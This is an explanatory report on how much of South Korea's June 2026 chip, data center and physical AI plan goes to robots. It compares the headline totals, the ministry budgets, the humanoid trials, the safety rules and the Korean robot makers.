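# Robotics investment in South Korea's $880 billion AI plan of June 2026

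## The June 2026 plan and the place of robots in it

On 29 June 2026 the South Korean government announced three industrial "mega-projects", in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centers. Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines, and the Korean project is mostly about robots. President Lee Jae Myung presented the plan at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul, with his ministers and the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group.

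*Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), the official account of the day, puts the cost at 1,558 trillion won. Foreign headlines gave a smaller figure; Bloomberg counted 1,350 trillion won, or about $880 billion, according to The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026). Samil PwC, a Korean accounting firm, counted 1,461 trillion won in a July brief, *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026). The totals differ partly because they include different items. Four memory-chip plants at 800 trillion won and data centers at 550 trillion add up to Bloomberg's 1,350 trillion, and Samil PwC also included 81 trillion for chip packaging and 30 trillion for chip research. If Bloomberg reached its total this way, neither its figure nor Samil PwC's includes any money for robots.

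Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix will each build two memory chip plants in the southwest, around Gwangju, which would become the country's second chip region after greater Seoul. SK, GS and Naver plan 8.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in a first phase and another 10 gigawatts by 2035. The robot project covers humanoids for ten industries, Korean AI models to run them, Korean components, and production sites in the southwest and southeast.

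Companies put up most of the money, while the government supplies power, water, land and permits. In *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*, Moon (2026) reported that Lee acknowledged that the companies make the investment decisions. Lee denied accusations that he was pressuring them and promised to appoint a director in Cheong Wa Dae to run all three projects. The opposition People Power Party called the plan interventionist, though the dispute is sharpest over the southwestern chip site, according to GR Korea's *Korea’s Quantum Leap* (2026).

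The government's list of AI projects in August 2025 already included humanoids for logistics and manufacturing, according to *Korea maps 30 AI, deep tech projects to reignite economy* (2025), a Korea Herald article reprinted by Dawn. A month later the industry ministry set up the M.AX Alliance, which has ten divisions for AI in manufacturing. M.AX is the government's name for bringing AI and robots into factories. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the alliance was aiming for an AI model for industrial humanoids by 2028 and production of at least 1,000 robots a year from 2029. The June plan made these efforts part of a larger program and brought them the president's attention.

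나라경제's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), a collection of columns by ministry officials, lists the industry ministry's ten main tasks for the second half of 2026. The mega-projects come first, but nearly every measure under that heading concerns chips, including a support team for the industry, a special budget account and faster permits for the southwestern cluster. Robots appear there only in a target to train 110,000 people for the chip and robot industries combined. The ministry's humanoid trials come further down the list, under M.AX.

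### Physical AI, humanoids and robot foundation models

Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a path an engineer has programmed. They are fast and accurate when every part arrives in the same place, but if a part arrives crooked, the arm will usually miss it or stop. Physical AI replaces the fixed path with a model that works out the next movement from camera images and sensor readings. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) describes it as "autonomous adaptive behavioral intelligence", according to *과기정통부 "피지컬AI 수출하는 나라로"...3년 내 집중육성* (박, ZDNet Korea, 2026).

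A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape. Factories have stairs, door handles, carts and hand tools made for people, and a robot with legs and hands might be able to use them without anyone rebuilding the production line. But a humanoid has many more joints to build and power, and it has to keep its balance, so an arm on a wheeled base is still the simpler choice for many jobs.

A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on varied robot data, that engineers can adapt to many robots and tasks. The older practice was to train a separate model for each machine and job. With a foundation model, a company would start from general skills, such as grasping or planning a sequence of steps, and train the model further on a modest amount of data from its own production line. MSIT wants a Korean model that can make its own plans, carry out long tasks and handle objects precisely.

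The obstacle is a lack of data. Language models learned from enormous quantities of existing text, but nobody has a comparable store of robot movements that records camera view, joint angles and grip force together. At the briefing, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that bringing physical AI up to the level of language models "could take 100,000 years at the current pace", Herald Business reported. He proposed collecting as much real data as possible and generating the rest in simulation. For the simulation, MSIT is counting on a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts. Such a model can produce training examples in bulk, and a robot can also use it to test a plan before moving.

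### From factory data to robots and back

Lee presented the three projects as a single system. In Caixin Global's summary, factory data feeds AI data centers and then returns to manufacturing and robotics. Samil PwC describes the same system with chips as the brain, physical AI as the body and data centers as the infrastructure.

The plan's reasoning starts with Korean car plants, shipyards and electronics factories, which produce data whenever they run, some of it from skilled workers whose techniques nobody has written down. Data centers train AI models on that data, and robot makers load the models into robots that work in the same kinds of factories. The robots record what they do, including their mistakes, and those records are used to train the next model. Both the data centers and the robots need chips, which Korea makes. A country with all of these pieces could run the whole process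 at home and sell the result abroad.

This is a reasonable argument about where Korea might have an edge. Korea was a fast follower in language models, but physical AI is at an earlier stage. 박 describes a contest led by the United States, which is strong across AI, and China, which is strong in hardware, while Korea has some of both strengths. But the connections between the pieces are in very different states.

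Korea has a great deal of factory data, but 박 notes that data fit for training physical AI is scarce everywhere. A log of furnace temperatures, for example, can help software schedule maintenance but is no use to a robot learning to seat a connector. In June 2026 five institutes signed an agreement to link and use manufacturing data. According to The Asia Business Daily's *M.AX Expands Beyond Manufacturing to Management... Government Launches 'AI Agent' Project*, the data is to pass from a project on industrial AI software to a project on AI agents and whatever follows, so robots will not be the first use for it. A separate project to record the know-how of master craftsmen, funded from this year's supplementary budget, comes closer to what robots need.

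The link between the new data centers and robots is so far only an intention. According to Samil PwC, the first-phase centers will start up in stages from 2029. The science minister wants a general-purpose physical AI model within three years of the briefing, by mid-2029, so the model would have to be nearly finished before the first centers could help much. The government has also emphasized goals other than robot training for the centers. *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions...* (Bae, 2026), a Herald Business report, lists support for Korean power and cooling equipment and for Korean chips in AI inference, the running of finished models for users. A consortium that includes LG Electronics, KT and the university KAIST began work on a world model in 2026, without the data centers that are supposed to support it.

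Returning the models to the factories, inside robots, is a target for 2028 and after. Until large numbers of robots are at work, they cannot send back much data.

The 800 trillion won for chips is for memory, where the demand comes from AI servers. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, explained the investment by the way AI has shifted demand for chips, Caixin Global reports. Samsung and SK Hynix would have the same reason to build even if Korea never made another robot. Besides memory, a robot needs a processor that can run its model on board, without waiting for a distant server. The industry ministry has a separate program for these processors, worth about 1 trillion won, which also covers cars, drones and home appliances. This program hardly involves the four big plants. It aims for prototypes in 2028, The Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025.

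### Many robots, few robot makers

The usual measure of a country's factory automation is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, which the International Federation of Robotics compiles. Samil PwC points out that Korea is among the world's heaviest users of robots by this measure. But robot density also rises when the number of manufacturing workers falls, and it counts all industrial robots in use, regardless of who made them.

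Korea is much weaker at making robots. Samil PwC describes a limited domestic capacity to design and build them and to control their parts and supply chains. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, put Korea's current share of the world humanoid market at about 1 percent, according to the Electronic Times article *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표”* (손, 2026). Kim was worried about China, which he said already had regional bases for mass-producing humanoids. GR Korea sums up the aim as a shift from using robots to making them.

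A country can use many robots without being able to make them. A car company can fill its plants with foreign robots and learn a good deal about running them without learning to make a gearbox for a robot's elbow. Heavy use does give Korea customers who know what a robot must do to be useful on a production line, and engineers who can tell when it fails. That can help a young robot industry, provided the customers buy from it.

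Korea's working-age population is also shrinking. In its column in 나라경제, the finance ministry counts this among the pressures lowering the economy's potential growth, the rate it can sustain without overheating. GR Korea puts that rate at 3.4 percent in 2013 and 1.9 percent in 2025. The plan came out during a boom, with output in the first half of 2026 up 3.8 percent on the year before, but the finance ministry itself complains that the gains have stayed largely in the chip industry and around Seoul. Robots are supposed to help the rest of manufacturing produce more with fewer workers.

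As the workforce shrinks, there are also fewer skilled workers to learn from. Kim Seong-yeol, who heads the industry ministry's industrial growth office, told a forum at the National Assembly in March 2026 that master craftsmen were disappearing from an auto parts factory in Daegu and a foundry site in Seoul's Seongsu-dong, Digital Today reported. He wants a "manufacturing digital library" of what they know. The data effort therefore has a deadline unrelated to China, because there is little chance to record craftsmen at work after they retire.

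### The 3M strategy and its two goals

Kim Jung-kwan's ministry, the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (MOTIR), calls its answer the 3M strategy. Its contents, as the Electronic Times reporter 류 (2026), in *새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다*, and Samil PwC set them out, are these:

| Part | Purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| M.AX | Put AI and robots into factories | Humanoids for ten industries, on the market by 2028; more than 1,000 robots a year into workplaces |
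| Master | Build up Korean technology, parts and data | Ten data factories, each to produce, test and distribute robot training data for one industry; a Korean robot foundation model; research programs for hands, sensors and actuators (the motor, gear and control unit that moves a joint); 10,000 specialists in five years |
| Mass Production | Create places to build robots | A robot foundry, meant to build robots at volume, and a parts cluster at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the southwestern coast; production and testing around Daegu in the southeast |

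Kim also wants South Korea to have at least 30 specialized AI robot companies and a 20 percent share of the world humanoid market. The Next Web reports that the share would rise to that level "over time" but gives no year. The government will buy humanoids for education, defense and disaster response to give their makers some early sales.

The plan has two headline goals for 2030, which press accounts tend to conflate. MOTIR wants Korea to be among the top three countries in AI robots, and MSIT wants it to be first in physical AI. MSIT's goal is higher but vaguer. It belongs to a separate strategy, which a ministers' meeting approved behind closed doors in late May and the ministry published on 1 July, and it covers agriculture, defense and care as well as manufacturing. A country could in principle come third in robots and first in physical AI if it led by enough in self-driving machines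 or self-adjusting production lines. It is hard to say how anyone would determine the ranking. A market researcher could at least check Kim's 20 percent target, though its deadline is unclear.

The ministries also differ on what to do first. 류 reports that MOTIR puts quick mass production ahead of technically perfect robots because it believes Korea cannot wait while China builds. MSIT is starting with data and a world-class general model, and plans to then spread the technology through industry. The industrial humanoids should be on the market in 2028, but MSIT's model may not be ready until mid-2029, so the first of those robots will probably have to run on something else, perhaps the model that the M.AX Alliance promised for 2028.

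## How much of the money goes to robots

The headline figure of $880 billion consists of 800 trillion won for chip plants and 550 trillion won for data centers, with nothing for robots. Traceable funding for robots is mostly public and totals at most about 3 trillion won for 2027. The total is hard to calculate because ministries have announced overlapping sums and newspapers have reported three different totals for the same program.

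### What the big totals contain

Bloomberg's dollar figure roughly matches the exchange rate at the time. In the Associated Press report *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, Kim (2026) converted 800 trillion won at about 1,544 won to the dollar. At that rate, 1,350 trillion won is $874 billion. The won has since risen. In early December, The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) used a rate of about 1,328, which would make the same plan worth just over $1 trillion, so amounts in won are safer to compare.

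Samil PwC's total of 1,461 trillion won also covers chip packaging and research. The packaging plants, in the central Chungcheong region, are for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. Unlike the rest of the total, the research money is government spending over 15 years, according to Bae of Herald Business.

The official total is 1,558 trillion won, but Theresia itemizes only the 800 trillion and the 550 trillion, which leaves 208 trillion. Packaging and chip research would account for 111 trillion of that if the government counted them, and it is unclear what the other 97 trillion is for. Some of it could be for robots, such as Hyundai Motor Group's investment at Saemangeum, which belongs to the robot project and is in neither itemized list. But even if the whole 97 trillion were for robots, it would be only 6 percent of the official total.

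On the day of the briefing, 박 (2026) gave a larger total for the plan in *AI·반도체에 2500조… ‘대한민국 대도약’ 시동*: about 2,500 trillion won, including some 1,000 trillion for data centers and 1,100 trillion for chips. Much of the difference from the headline figure comes from the second phase of data centers. Bae reports that data center investment will pass 1,000 trillion won by 2035, while the headline figure includes only the 550 trillion planned through 2029.

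By November the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, was putting the plan at 1,600 trillion won, presumably the official total rounded up. *김정관 산업부 장관 “3대 메가프로젝트로 저성장 끊어내고 AI 강국으로 도약”* (최, 2026) reports that he used the figure at a forum of the National Economic Advisory Council. Experts at the forum said the plan focused too heavily on chip plants and data centers, a criticism the itemized totals support. They wanted it to cover more of the industrial ecosystem, including manufacturing data and the use of AI.

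### The August program

The clearest commitment to robots came two months after the briefing. On 27 August 2026, a meeting chaired by the budget minister, Park Hong-geun, approved a spending program that runs to 2030. It includes 2.3 trillion won for humanoids, starting with 600 billion in 2027, and 2.8 trillion for trials of physical AI in eight industries (이, 2026, *정부, 4년간 휴머노이드에 2.3조·피지컬AI에 2.8조 투자*). Together, these come to 5.1 trillion won. Companies are supposed to add matching funds to the humanoid part.

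Two other newspapers reported different totals for the same program on the same day. The headline figure was 4.3 trillion won in 곽 (2026), *휴머노이드·피지컬AI에 4.3조 투입…혁신기업엔 최대 100억 지원*, and 6.7 trillion won in 이데일리's *박홍근 “피지컬 AI·휴머노이드 생태계에 6.7조 투입…골든타임 잡겠다”* (2026). The higher figure may include about 1.6 trillion won in matching money from the companies. The lower figure is harder to explain. The 5.1 trillion won figure is the most useful of the three because it has two known parts, both public spending.

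Park said he wanted Korean technology in the robot from head to toe. The program's target is to raise the Korean share of key components from 45 to 80 percent, and public bodies are to buy 1,080 Korean humanoids, 곽 reports. Those purchases would be a real help to companies that have hardly sold any, though they equal only about one year's worth of the robots the government wants in workplaces. Participants at the same meeting also agreed to overhaul 232 support programs for small businesses and put the expected savings of 4 trillion won into growing companies. Some of those may be robot companies, but the savings can't be counted as robot funding yet.

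### The physical AI budget for 2027

In its budget proposal for 2027, the government raised spending on physical AI from 900 billion won to 3.1 trillion. This is a broader category than robots in factories. Officials from several ministries explained it to companies in Seoul on 13 October, and 김 (2026), in *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*, a ZDNet Korea report, lists what they offered:

- The science ministry, MSIT, has about 55 billion won for a general-purpose physical AI model and 40 billion for a training center where companies can record robot movements.
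- A further 26 billion won is for robots that sort mail of irregular size and shape, probably with two consortia.
- Three port projects, for cranes, cargo vehicles and the software that coordinates them, have about 15 billion won between them in 2027.
- The agriculture ministry plans to spend about 78 billion won over five years on machines that plow, tend crops and harvest without a driver.

The largest item is a new program for small manufacturers, which gets 172.8 billion won in 2027 and 340 billion over three years. A factory can apply for up to 1 billion won over two years to try a robot on work that ordinary automation handles badly, such as picking up products of varying shape. For dangerous work, the limit is 2.5 billion. In both cases the state pays at most 70 percent of the cost. Developers of robots and AI can get 200 million to 400 million won for a one-year test of their technology.

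The biggest grants are for factories that combine several kinds of physical AI on one site. The small-business ministry will first pay for feasibility studies and designs, then choose the best and support construction with 1.5 billion won a year for three years. The whole 340 billion won would fund about 75 factories at that level, or 340 if it all went on the 1 billion won grants. Either way, the program can show that the technology works, but most small manufacturers would have to buy their robots without it. A separate program is meant to bring large companies' AI models to 63 small manufacturers in 2027.

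The items for which 김 gives a 2027 amount total about 309 billion won, a tenth of the 3.1 trillion. Most of the rest seems to be for other trials. Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, quotes Park as promising 2.6 trillion won for physical AI demonstration projects. That is nearly as much as the August program's budget for trials in the eight industries through 2030. Either Park was including many projects from outside that program or his figure covers more than one year.

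The government plans to spend 62 billion won in 2027 on sensors, actuators and batteries for humanoids, more than five times the 2026 amount, according to the Newspim report *휴머노이드 부품 국산화 속도…정부, 내년 620억 투입* (김, 2026). This is probably included in the 600 billion won for humanoids.

### Regional AI adoption and the overlaps

MSIT has its own program to help industries outside Seoul adopt AI. *지역 AX 1조4131억원 투자…정부, 피지컬 AI '세계 1위 도약' 시동* (박, 2026), which reported on the ministry's strategy when it was published on 1 July, puts the program's cost at 1.4131 trillion won over five years to 2030. The ministry credits 2025 projects in North Jeolla and South Gyeongsang provinces with productivity gains of more than 20 percent. It intends to test Korean physical AI through the program, but it doesn't say what share of the money will go to robots, and a factory can adopt AI without buying a robot.

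MSIT has also talked of spending 20 trillion won on physical AI in future budgets to create 100 trillion won of added value, but it gives no end date. At the 2027 rate of 3.1 trillion won a year, spending that much would take about six and a half years.

These sums fit inside one another to some extent:

| Public money | Amount (won) | Period | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August program: humanoids and trials in eight industries | 5.1 trillion | 2027–2030 | Its 2027 portion is probably in the physical AI budget |
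| Physical AI budget, all ministries | 3.1 trillion | 2027 | Part of the budget for the three mega-projects |
| Budget for all three mega-projects | 21.3 trillion | 2027 | Includes the physical AI budget; also covers chips, data centers, power and water |
| Regional AI adoption | 1.4131 trillion | Five years to 2030 | Its 2027 portion may be in the physical AI budget, and some projects may also count as August trials |
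| Trials at small manufacturers | 340 billion | Three years from 2027 | The 172.8 billion for 2027 is in the physical AI budget |
| MSIT's forecast for physical AI | 20 trillion | Not given | Probably covers most of the physical AI spending above |

The second and third rows are the easiest to connect. *로봇이 우편물 분류하고 농사짓고…범부처 피지컬 AI 개발·실증 확대* (정, 2026) describes the 3.1 trillion won as the 2027 budget for physical AI, one of the three mega-projects, so it is part of the 21.3 trillion won. The ministries have not explained how the other figures are related, so the table gives the most likely reading.

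A cautious estimate of the public money for robots to 2030 is 5.1 trillion won, the amount in the August program. A generous estimate is 12.4 trillion won, which includes the whole physical AI budget, even tractors and port cranes, and assumes that it stays at 3.1 trillion won a year for four years.

### Robots as a share of the plan

The 5.1 trillion won equals just under 0.4 percent of the 1,350 trillion in the headline. The 2.3 trillion for humanoids alone equals less than 0.2 percent, and the generous estimate of 12.4 trillion equals about 0.9 percent. In each case the robot money is on top of the 1,350 trillion, so these percentages show only relative size.

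These shares are also rough, because they compare four years of public spending in the August program with company investment over a much longer period in the headline total. The government hasn't said how long that period is, but Samil PwC puts it at "ten years or more" based on the construction plans. If the 1,350 trillion won were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to 135 trillion a year. The August program comes to nearly 1.3 trillion a year, so robots would account for about 1 percent.

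The comparison also leaves out what companies will spend on robots, including their matching money and Hyundai's investment at Saemangeum. And memory plants are exceptionally expensive. Bae notes that the 800 trillion won for four of them is more than the government's annual budget, about 728 trillion in 2026. A laboratory can develop a robot hand, or record a few thousand hours of welding, for a tiny fraction of the cost of one plant. So the small share doesn't prove that the government cares little about robots, but it does make the $880 billion total a very poor measure of how much Korea is investing in them.

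It is fairer to compare physical AI's public funding with other public spending. Jun reports that the 2027 proposal had 21.3 trillion won for the three mega-projects, 97.2 percent more than in 2026. Physical AI's 3.1 trillion is about 15 percent of that. The increase implies a 2026 budget of 10.8 trillion for the three projects, of which physical AI's 900 billion would be about 8 percent. If the government counted both years in the same way, physical AI's share nearly doubled while the total budget also nearly doubled. Physical AI is still the smaller part of the budget, but this is a much bigger change than the headline total suggests.

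### What the National Assembly passed

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, the legal deadline, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. Members cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, bringing the budget to 825 trillion won, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026).

The parties disagreed most over a new Future Fund, through which the government will spend extra tax revenue from the chip boom on future growth and regional development. The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the revenue to repay debt, The Korea Times reported. In the compromise, the parties cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. They also lowered the share of its spending that the government can change without the Assembly's approval, from 30 to 20 percent, and legally allowed the fund to redeem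 government bonds with spare money.

Robots were not prominent in the deal. The presidential office named jobs, household finance, housing, childcare and school buildings as the areas that gained (문, 2026, *靑 "내년도 예산안 여야 합의 통과에 감사"*). Neither 문 nor 조 reports a change to the 3.1 trillion won for physical AI. That amount may be unchanged, but the cut to the Future Fund could have reduced it, because ministries have put some of their industrial projects in the fund. The small Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the disputed items had gone to a negotiating group that keeps no minutes, which makes it harder to trace any one of them. Until the government publishes a final figure for all ministries, the 3.1 trillion won is best read as its request.

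The industry ministry, MOTIR, has a 2027 budget of 13.4 trillion won, 42.3 percent more than in 2026 and 171 billion won more than the government had proposed (박, 2026, *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화*). It also has about 830 billion won of projects in the Future Fund. Its spending on AI in manufacturing and the mega-projects more than doubled, to 3.7 trillion won. The new money explicitly for robots is 41 billion won to strengthen the Korean robot industry, equal to just over 1 percent of that 3.7 trillion.

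Much larger new items are for manufacturing data and software. The ministry has 243.4 billion won for AI tools that draw on skilled workers' unwritten knowledge, and 115.8 billion for a national library of manufacturing data, much like the one ministry official Kim Seong-yeol called for in March. Another 119.3 billion is for autonomous manufacturing under M.AX, and 92.3 billion is for AI factories and an AI model for manufacturing. All four items could benefit robots, but they could also benefit inspection cameras and scheduling software, which are easier to install and which a factory manager may well choose first. The new project for the southwestern chip cluster has 1.5 trillion won, more than twice as much as these four items together.

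### The National Growth Fund

Budget money for trials and research mostly comes as grants, which companies do not repay. The National Growth Fund, a state-backed fund for strategic industries, can also offer loans and equity investment. A loan suits a company that can already predict its sales, such as a parts maker that has a contract and needs a bigger plant. A young robot company with little revenue would struggle to pay the interest, so equity suits it better. The fund buys a stake, the company owes no repayments, and the fund shares the loss if the robots do not sell.

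On 1 July, two days after the briefing, Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, promised that the fund would provide "sufficient investment support" to draw private money into physical AI. The commission's notice of the meeting, *FSC and MOTIR jointly hold meeting on strengthening support for physical AI* (2026), gives no amount. At the October briefing, another commission official, Kim Ki-hong, said companies can propose a project through the state-owned Korea Development Bank or a related agency, and the fund can then support long-term technology investment or infrastructure, 김 of ZDNet Korea reports.

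The estimates above leave out the fund because neither the notice nor 김's report names a robot company that has received money from it, or gives a sum reserved for such companies. Adding the fund's loans to the grants would be wrong in any case. If a company borrows 100 billion won and repays it, the state has taken a risk and perhaps given up some interest, but it has not spent 100 billion won.

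### How firm the company pledges are

Samil PwC puts the companies' own totals at 2,655 trillion won for Samsung and 2,100 trillion for SK Group. Together that is 4,755 trillion, three and a half times the government's headline figure. It warns that both totals include some existing investment and partly overlap with the government's list. SK's total, for example, includes 600 trillion won for Yongin, south of Seoul, where the company was already planning plants, and 400 trillion for the southwest, half of the government's 800 trillion.

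Samsung Electronics expects to invest about 2,450 trillion won in Korea between 2026 and 2040, according to its notice to investors, *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026). Two thirds of this, 1,650 trillion won, is for Yongin and Samsung's existing chip complexes. The period began on 1 January 2026, half a year before the briefing. Much of the total is therefore money Samsung would have spent anyway at sites it already had in mind, now counted over a longer period and presented as a new plan. The government's smaller total is better in this respect because its largest item is for plants in a region where the two companies had no memory plants before.

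Nothing in the June announcement appears to bind the companies. Samsung issued its notice as a "fair disclosure", which gives all investors the same information at once, and marked the contents as forward-looking and subject to change. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, called Gwangju a candidate site, according to Bae. BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea’s three chip and AI ‘mega projects’* (2026) reports that Samsung was considering the city because it expected government support with electricity and water. Samsung would have reason to delay construction if that support came late.

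The government can offer companies incentives to invest. Besides the 1.5 trillion won for the southwestern cluster, MOTIR's 2027 budget includes 700 billion won in special subsidies for companies that make large investments outside the capital region. These incentives are small next to a plant that costs 200 trillion won, and they would hardly persuade Samsung to go ahead if demand for memory fell. Companies pledged a further 312 trillion won for the southeast in July, after the headline totals had come out.

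The pledges for chip plants include no robot projects, so none would directly lose money if Samsung or SK Hynix postponed a plant. The chip industry affects robot funding through taxes. The government expects 2027 revenue to exceed 2026 revenue by more than 200 trillion won, and Jun attributes the rise to corporate and income taxes in the chip boom. That revenue makes it much easier to triple the physical AI budget in one year. A slump in memory chips would put pressure on the robot budget in 2028 and after, when the August program still has most of its humanoid money to spend.

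## Humanoids for ten manufacturing industries

The industry ministry, MOTIR, wants humanoids for ten industries on the market by 2028 and more than 1,000 robots a year going into Korean workplaces. Most of those robots will probably not be humanoids. The program was still at an early stage in December 2026, when twenty humanoids had permission to work outside safety fences. The first models may go on sale a year or more before an international safety standard for them exists.

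### The ten industries and the yearly target

Samil PwC's overview of the plan gives the number of industries but doesn't name them. Elsewhere in its brief, the firm mentions cars, shipbuilding, electronics and machinery as industries where the government wants to combine AI with robots. The first approved trials include loading ship structures and washing chip parts, so semiconductors are probably among the ten too. The M.AX Alliance's ten divisions are a different set. They include self-driving cars, AI chips and humanoid robots, according to The Korea Times.

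A company could use the same humanoid body in different industries and change the hands, covers and training for each. Loading ship structures takes strength and good footing, while washing chip parts takes a gentle grip and joints that keep liquid out. The plan includes so few robots that ten separate designs seem unlikely to pay for themselves.

Accounts of the yearly target differ. 류 writes of more than 1,000 humanoids a year, but Samil PwC's summary uses the broader term "specialized AI robots". The government's buying plans support the broader reading. It intends to buy about 1,700 robots in 2027 and about 5,000 in total by 2030, according to the Electronic Times' *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (2026). Korean humanoids account for 250 of the 2027 purchases and 1,080 of the 2030 total. That leaves about 1,100 robots a year from 2028 to 2030, including about 280 Korean humanoids,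 which is close to the June target. If both plans count the same robots, Korean humanoids make up only about a quarter of the yearly total. The rest could include foreign humanoids, arms and wheeled robots.

The June plan mainly moved up the M.AX Alliance's 2029 target. But it also changed the goal from producing 1,000 robots a year to placing them in workplaces, which the government could partly achieve with imports.

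### From a factory job to a purchase

MOTIR sets the targets, and the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), a public agency, runs the program. The day after the June briefing, *3대 메가프로젝트에 로봇업계도 대규모 수혜 기대* (설, 2026) reported that KIRIA was considering adding two tracks to its existing support, one for humanoids and one for public-service robots.

Two industry alliances connect the companies. In the M.AX Alliance, manufacturers such as Posco Group work with AI companies. Samil PwC reports that the government wants this alliance to lead in developing robots for each industry. The K-Humanoid Alliance consists mostly of robot makers and universities. The industry ministry launched it in April 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea forms K-Humanoid Alliance* (2025).

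Wowtale's *‘K-Humanoid Alliance’ Launches to Lead Next-Gen Robotics Revolution* (2025) describes the alliance's six groups of members, whose representatives form a steering committee. The alliance's first task is to develop a common AI model by 2028 that different makers could use in their own robots. The members also plan to work on robot hardware, chips and batteries, and to bring suppliers closer to customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Official Launch of K-Humanoid Alliance*. The alliance overlaps a good deal with the M.AX Alliance, which has a humanoid division and the same deadline for an AI model.

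KIRIA has an established procedure for trials of ordinary factory robots. Its March 2026 call for applicants, *2026년도 『첨단제조로봇 실증사업』 지원 과제 모집 공고*, uses a library of 215 "process models". Each is a manual for one kind of job, with an analysis of the process, drawings, robot and gripper specifications, operating steps and a budget. Factories apply to try a model, and KIRIA also supports trials with refurbished robots and at plants abroad.

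A humanoid trial starts with much less information. Until a robot has done the job for a while, nobody knows how many pieces it can handle in an hour or how often a person will have to step in. The people running the trial therefore have to write the manual as well as test it.

Korean safety rules have made even trials of humanoids difficult, because they require fences or similar guards around industrial robots. A humanoid has legs so that it can walk among workers and help them, which it can't do behind a fence. Some companies have used the regulatory sandbox, which grants temporary exemptions for trials, or added their own protective measures. But they have had to redesign their workspaces, the Electronic Times reports, even though humanoids are meant to fit into existing factories.

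On 13 October 2026, a MOTIR-led committee approved trials in which 20 mobile humanoids will share a space with workers. The jobs include washing chip parts and loading ship structures, according to *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려…반복 자동화 넘어 ‘M.AX 혁신’ 신호탄* (서, 2026). If each robot worked 2,000 hours in a year, the 20 would log 40,000 hours. That is enough to reveal common problems, but an accident that happens once in 100,000 hours would probably not occur in that time.

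After a successful trial, the maker needs a way to prove to other buyers that the robot is safe. This is harder for a humanoid than for a fixed arm. Besides weight, walking speed and joint power, a tester has to consider what happens when the robot falls over, bumps into someone, drops its load or misjudges a situation. KIRIA and other bodies have started to draft guidelines. The International Organization for Standardization is extending its robot standards to humanoids, but people in the industry expect a dedicated standard around 2029 at the earliest. Work on a certification center in Daegu began in 2026 and is due to finish in 2030.

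| Year | Robots | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 humanoids approved for trials outside fences | KIRIA and others begin drafting guidelines |
| 2027 | Government buys about 1,700 robots, including 250 Korean humanoids | Guidelines, if they are ready |
| 2028 | Humanoids for ten industries due on the market | No dedicated international standard likely |
| 2029 | More than 1,000 robots a year going into workplaces | Earliest likely date for a dedicated standard |
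| 2030 | Purchases reach about 5,000 robots, including 1,080 Korean humanoids | Daegu certification center due to open |

For the first year or two, companies will have to sell humanoids based on guidelines, exemptions and their own tests. A large manufacturer with its own safety engineers could manage that, but a small one would find it much harder, even with a government grant for the trial.

The first 250 humanoids the government buys will go to universities and national research institutes. Korean researchers mostly use Chinese robots today, 설 reports, and the government wants to give them Korean ones while manufacturers learn to mass-produce them. Laboratories are sensible first customers because a robot that falls over there doesn't stop a production line. But these purchases will be weak evidence of whether factories want the robots.

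The science ministry, MSIT, has a separate contest for a "national champion" humanoid. It will choose development teams from 2027 and the best platform in 2028, with a budget of 53.5 billion won over five years, according to 이데일리's *'국가대표 휴머노이드' 선발에 535억…국산화 기준 쟁점* (2026). The dispute is over how much of the robot must be Korean. More than half of the key components are foreign, so a strict rule could exclude robots that work well, while a loose one could reward a company for putting a Korean shell on Chinese parts.

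### The robot makers

Most established Korean robot companies became known for machines other than humanoids. Rainbow Robotics is an exception. It grew out of the KAIST laboratory that built the walking robot Hubo, and it belongs to the K-Humanoid Alliance. Its largest shareholder is Samsung Electronics, which has enough factories to be a major customer. Samsung recently set up a dedicated robot business and outlined an investment of about 60 trillion won, according to an Electronic Times column, *피지컬 AI 향한 '제조강국' 한국의 로봇 승부수* (2026). That would be almost 12 times the government's August program for humanoids and physical AI trials, but the investment is only an outline, the source is an opinion column, and the sum may cover more than robots.

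LG Electronics is developing CLOiD, a home robot that runs on an Nvidia robot processor and trains in Nvidia's simulator, according to *'호남 반도체 클러스터'에 피지컬 AI도 탄력…현대차·LG·두산, 밸류체인 구축 박차* (남, 2026). LG also makes actuators, and its sister companies make sensors and batteries, so the group could build much of a humanoid itself. LG is also setting up a site in Seoul to collect robot training data. A robot that can fold laundry would still need considerable development to keep pace with an assembly line.

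Doosan Robotics makes collaborative arms, which are light and slow enough to work beside people. It is focusing on expanding in North America and Europe and is also investing in physical AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Administration to Unveil Blueprint for 'K-Robotics' Development*. HD Hyundai Robotics, also an alliance member, makes industrial arms. Both companies already have factory customers and repair staff, which a start-up would need years to build. They also have a good reason not to rush into humanoids, since a successful one might compete with their arms.

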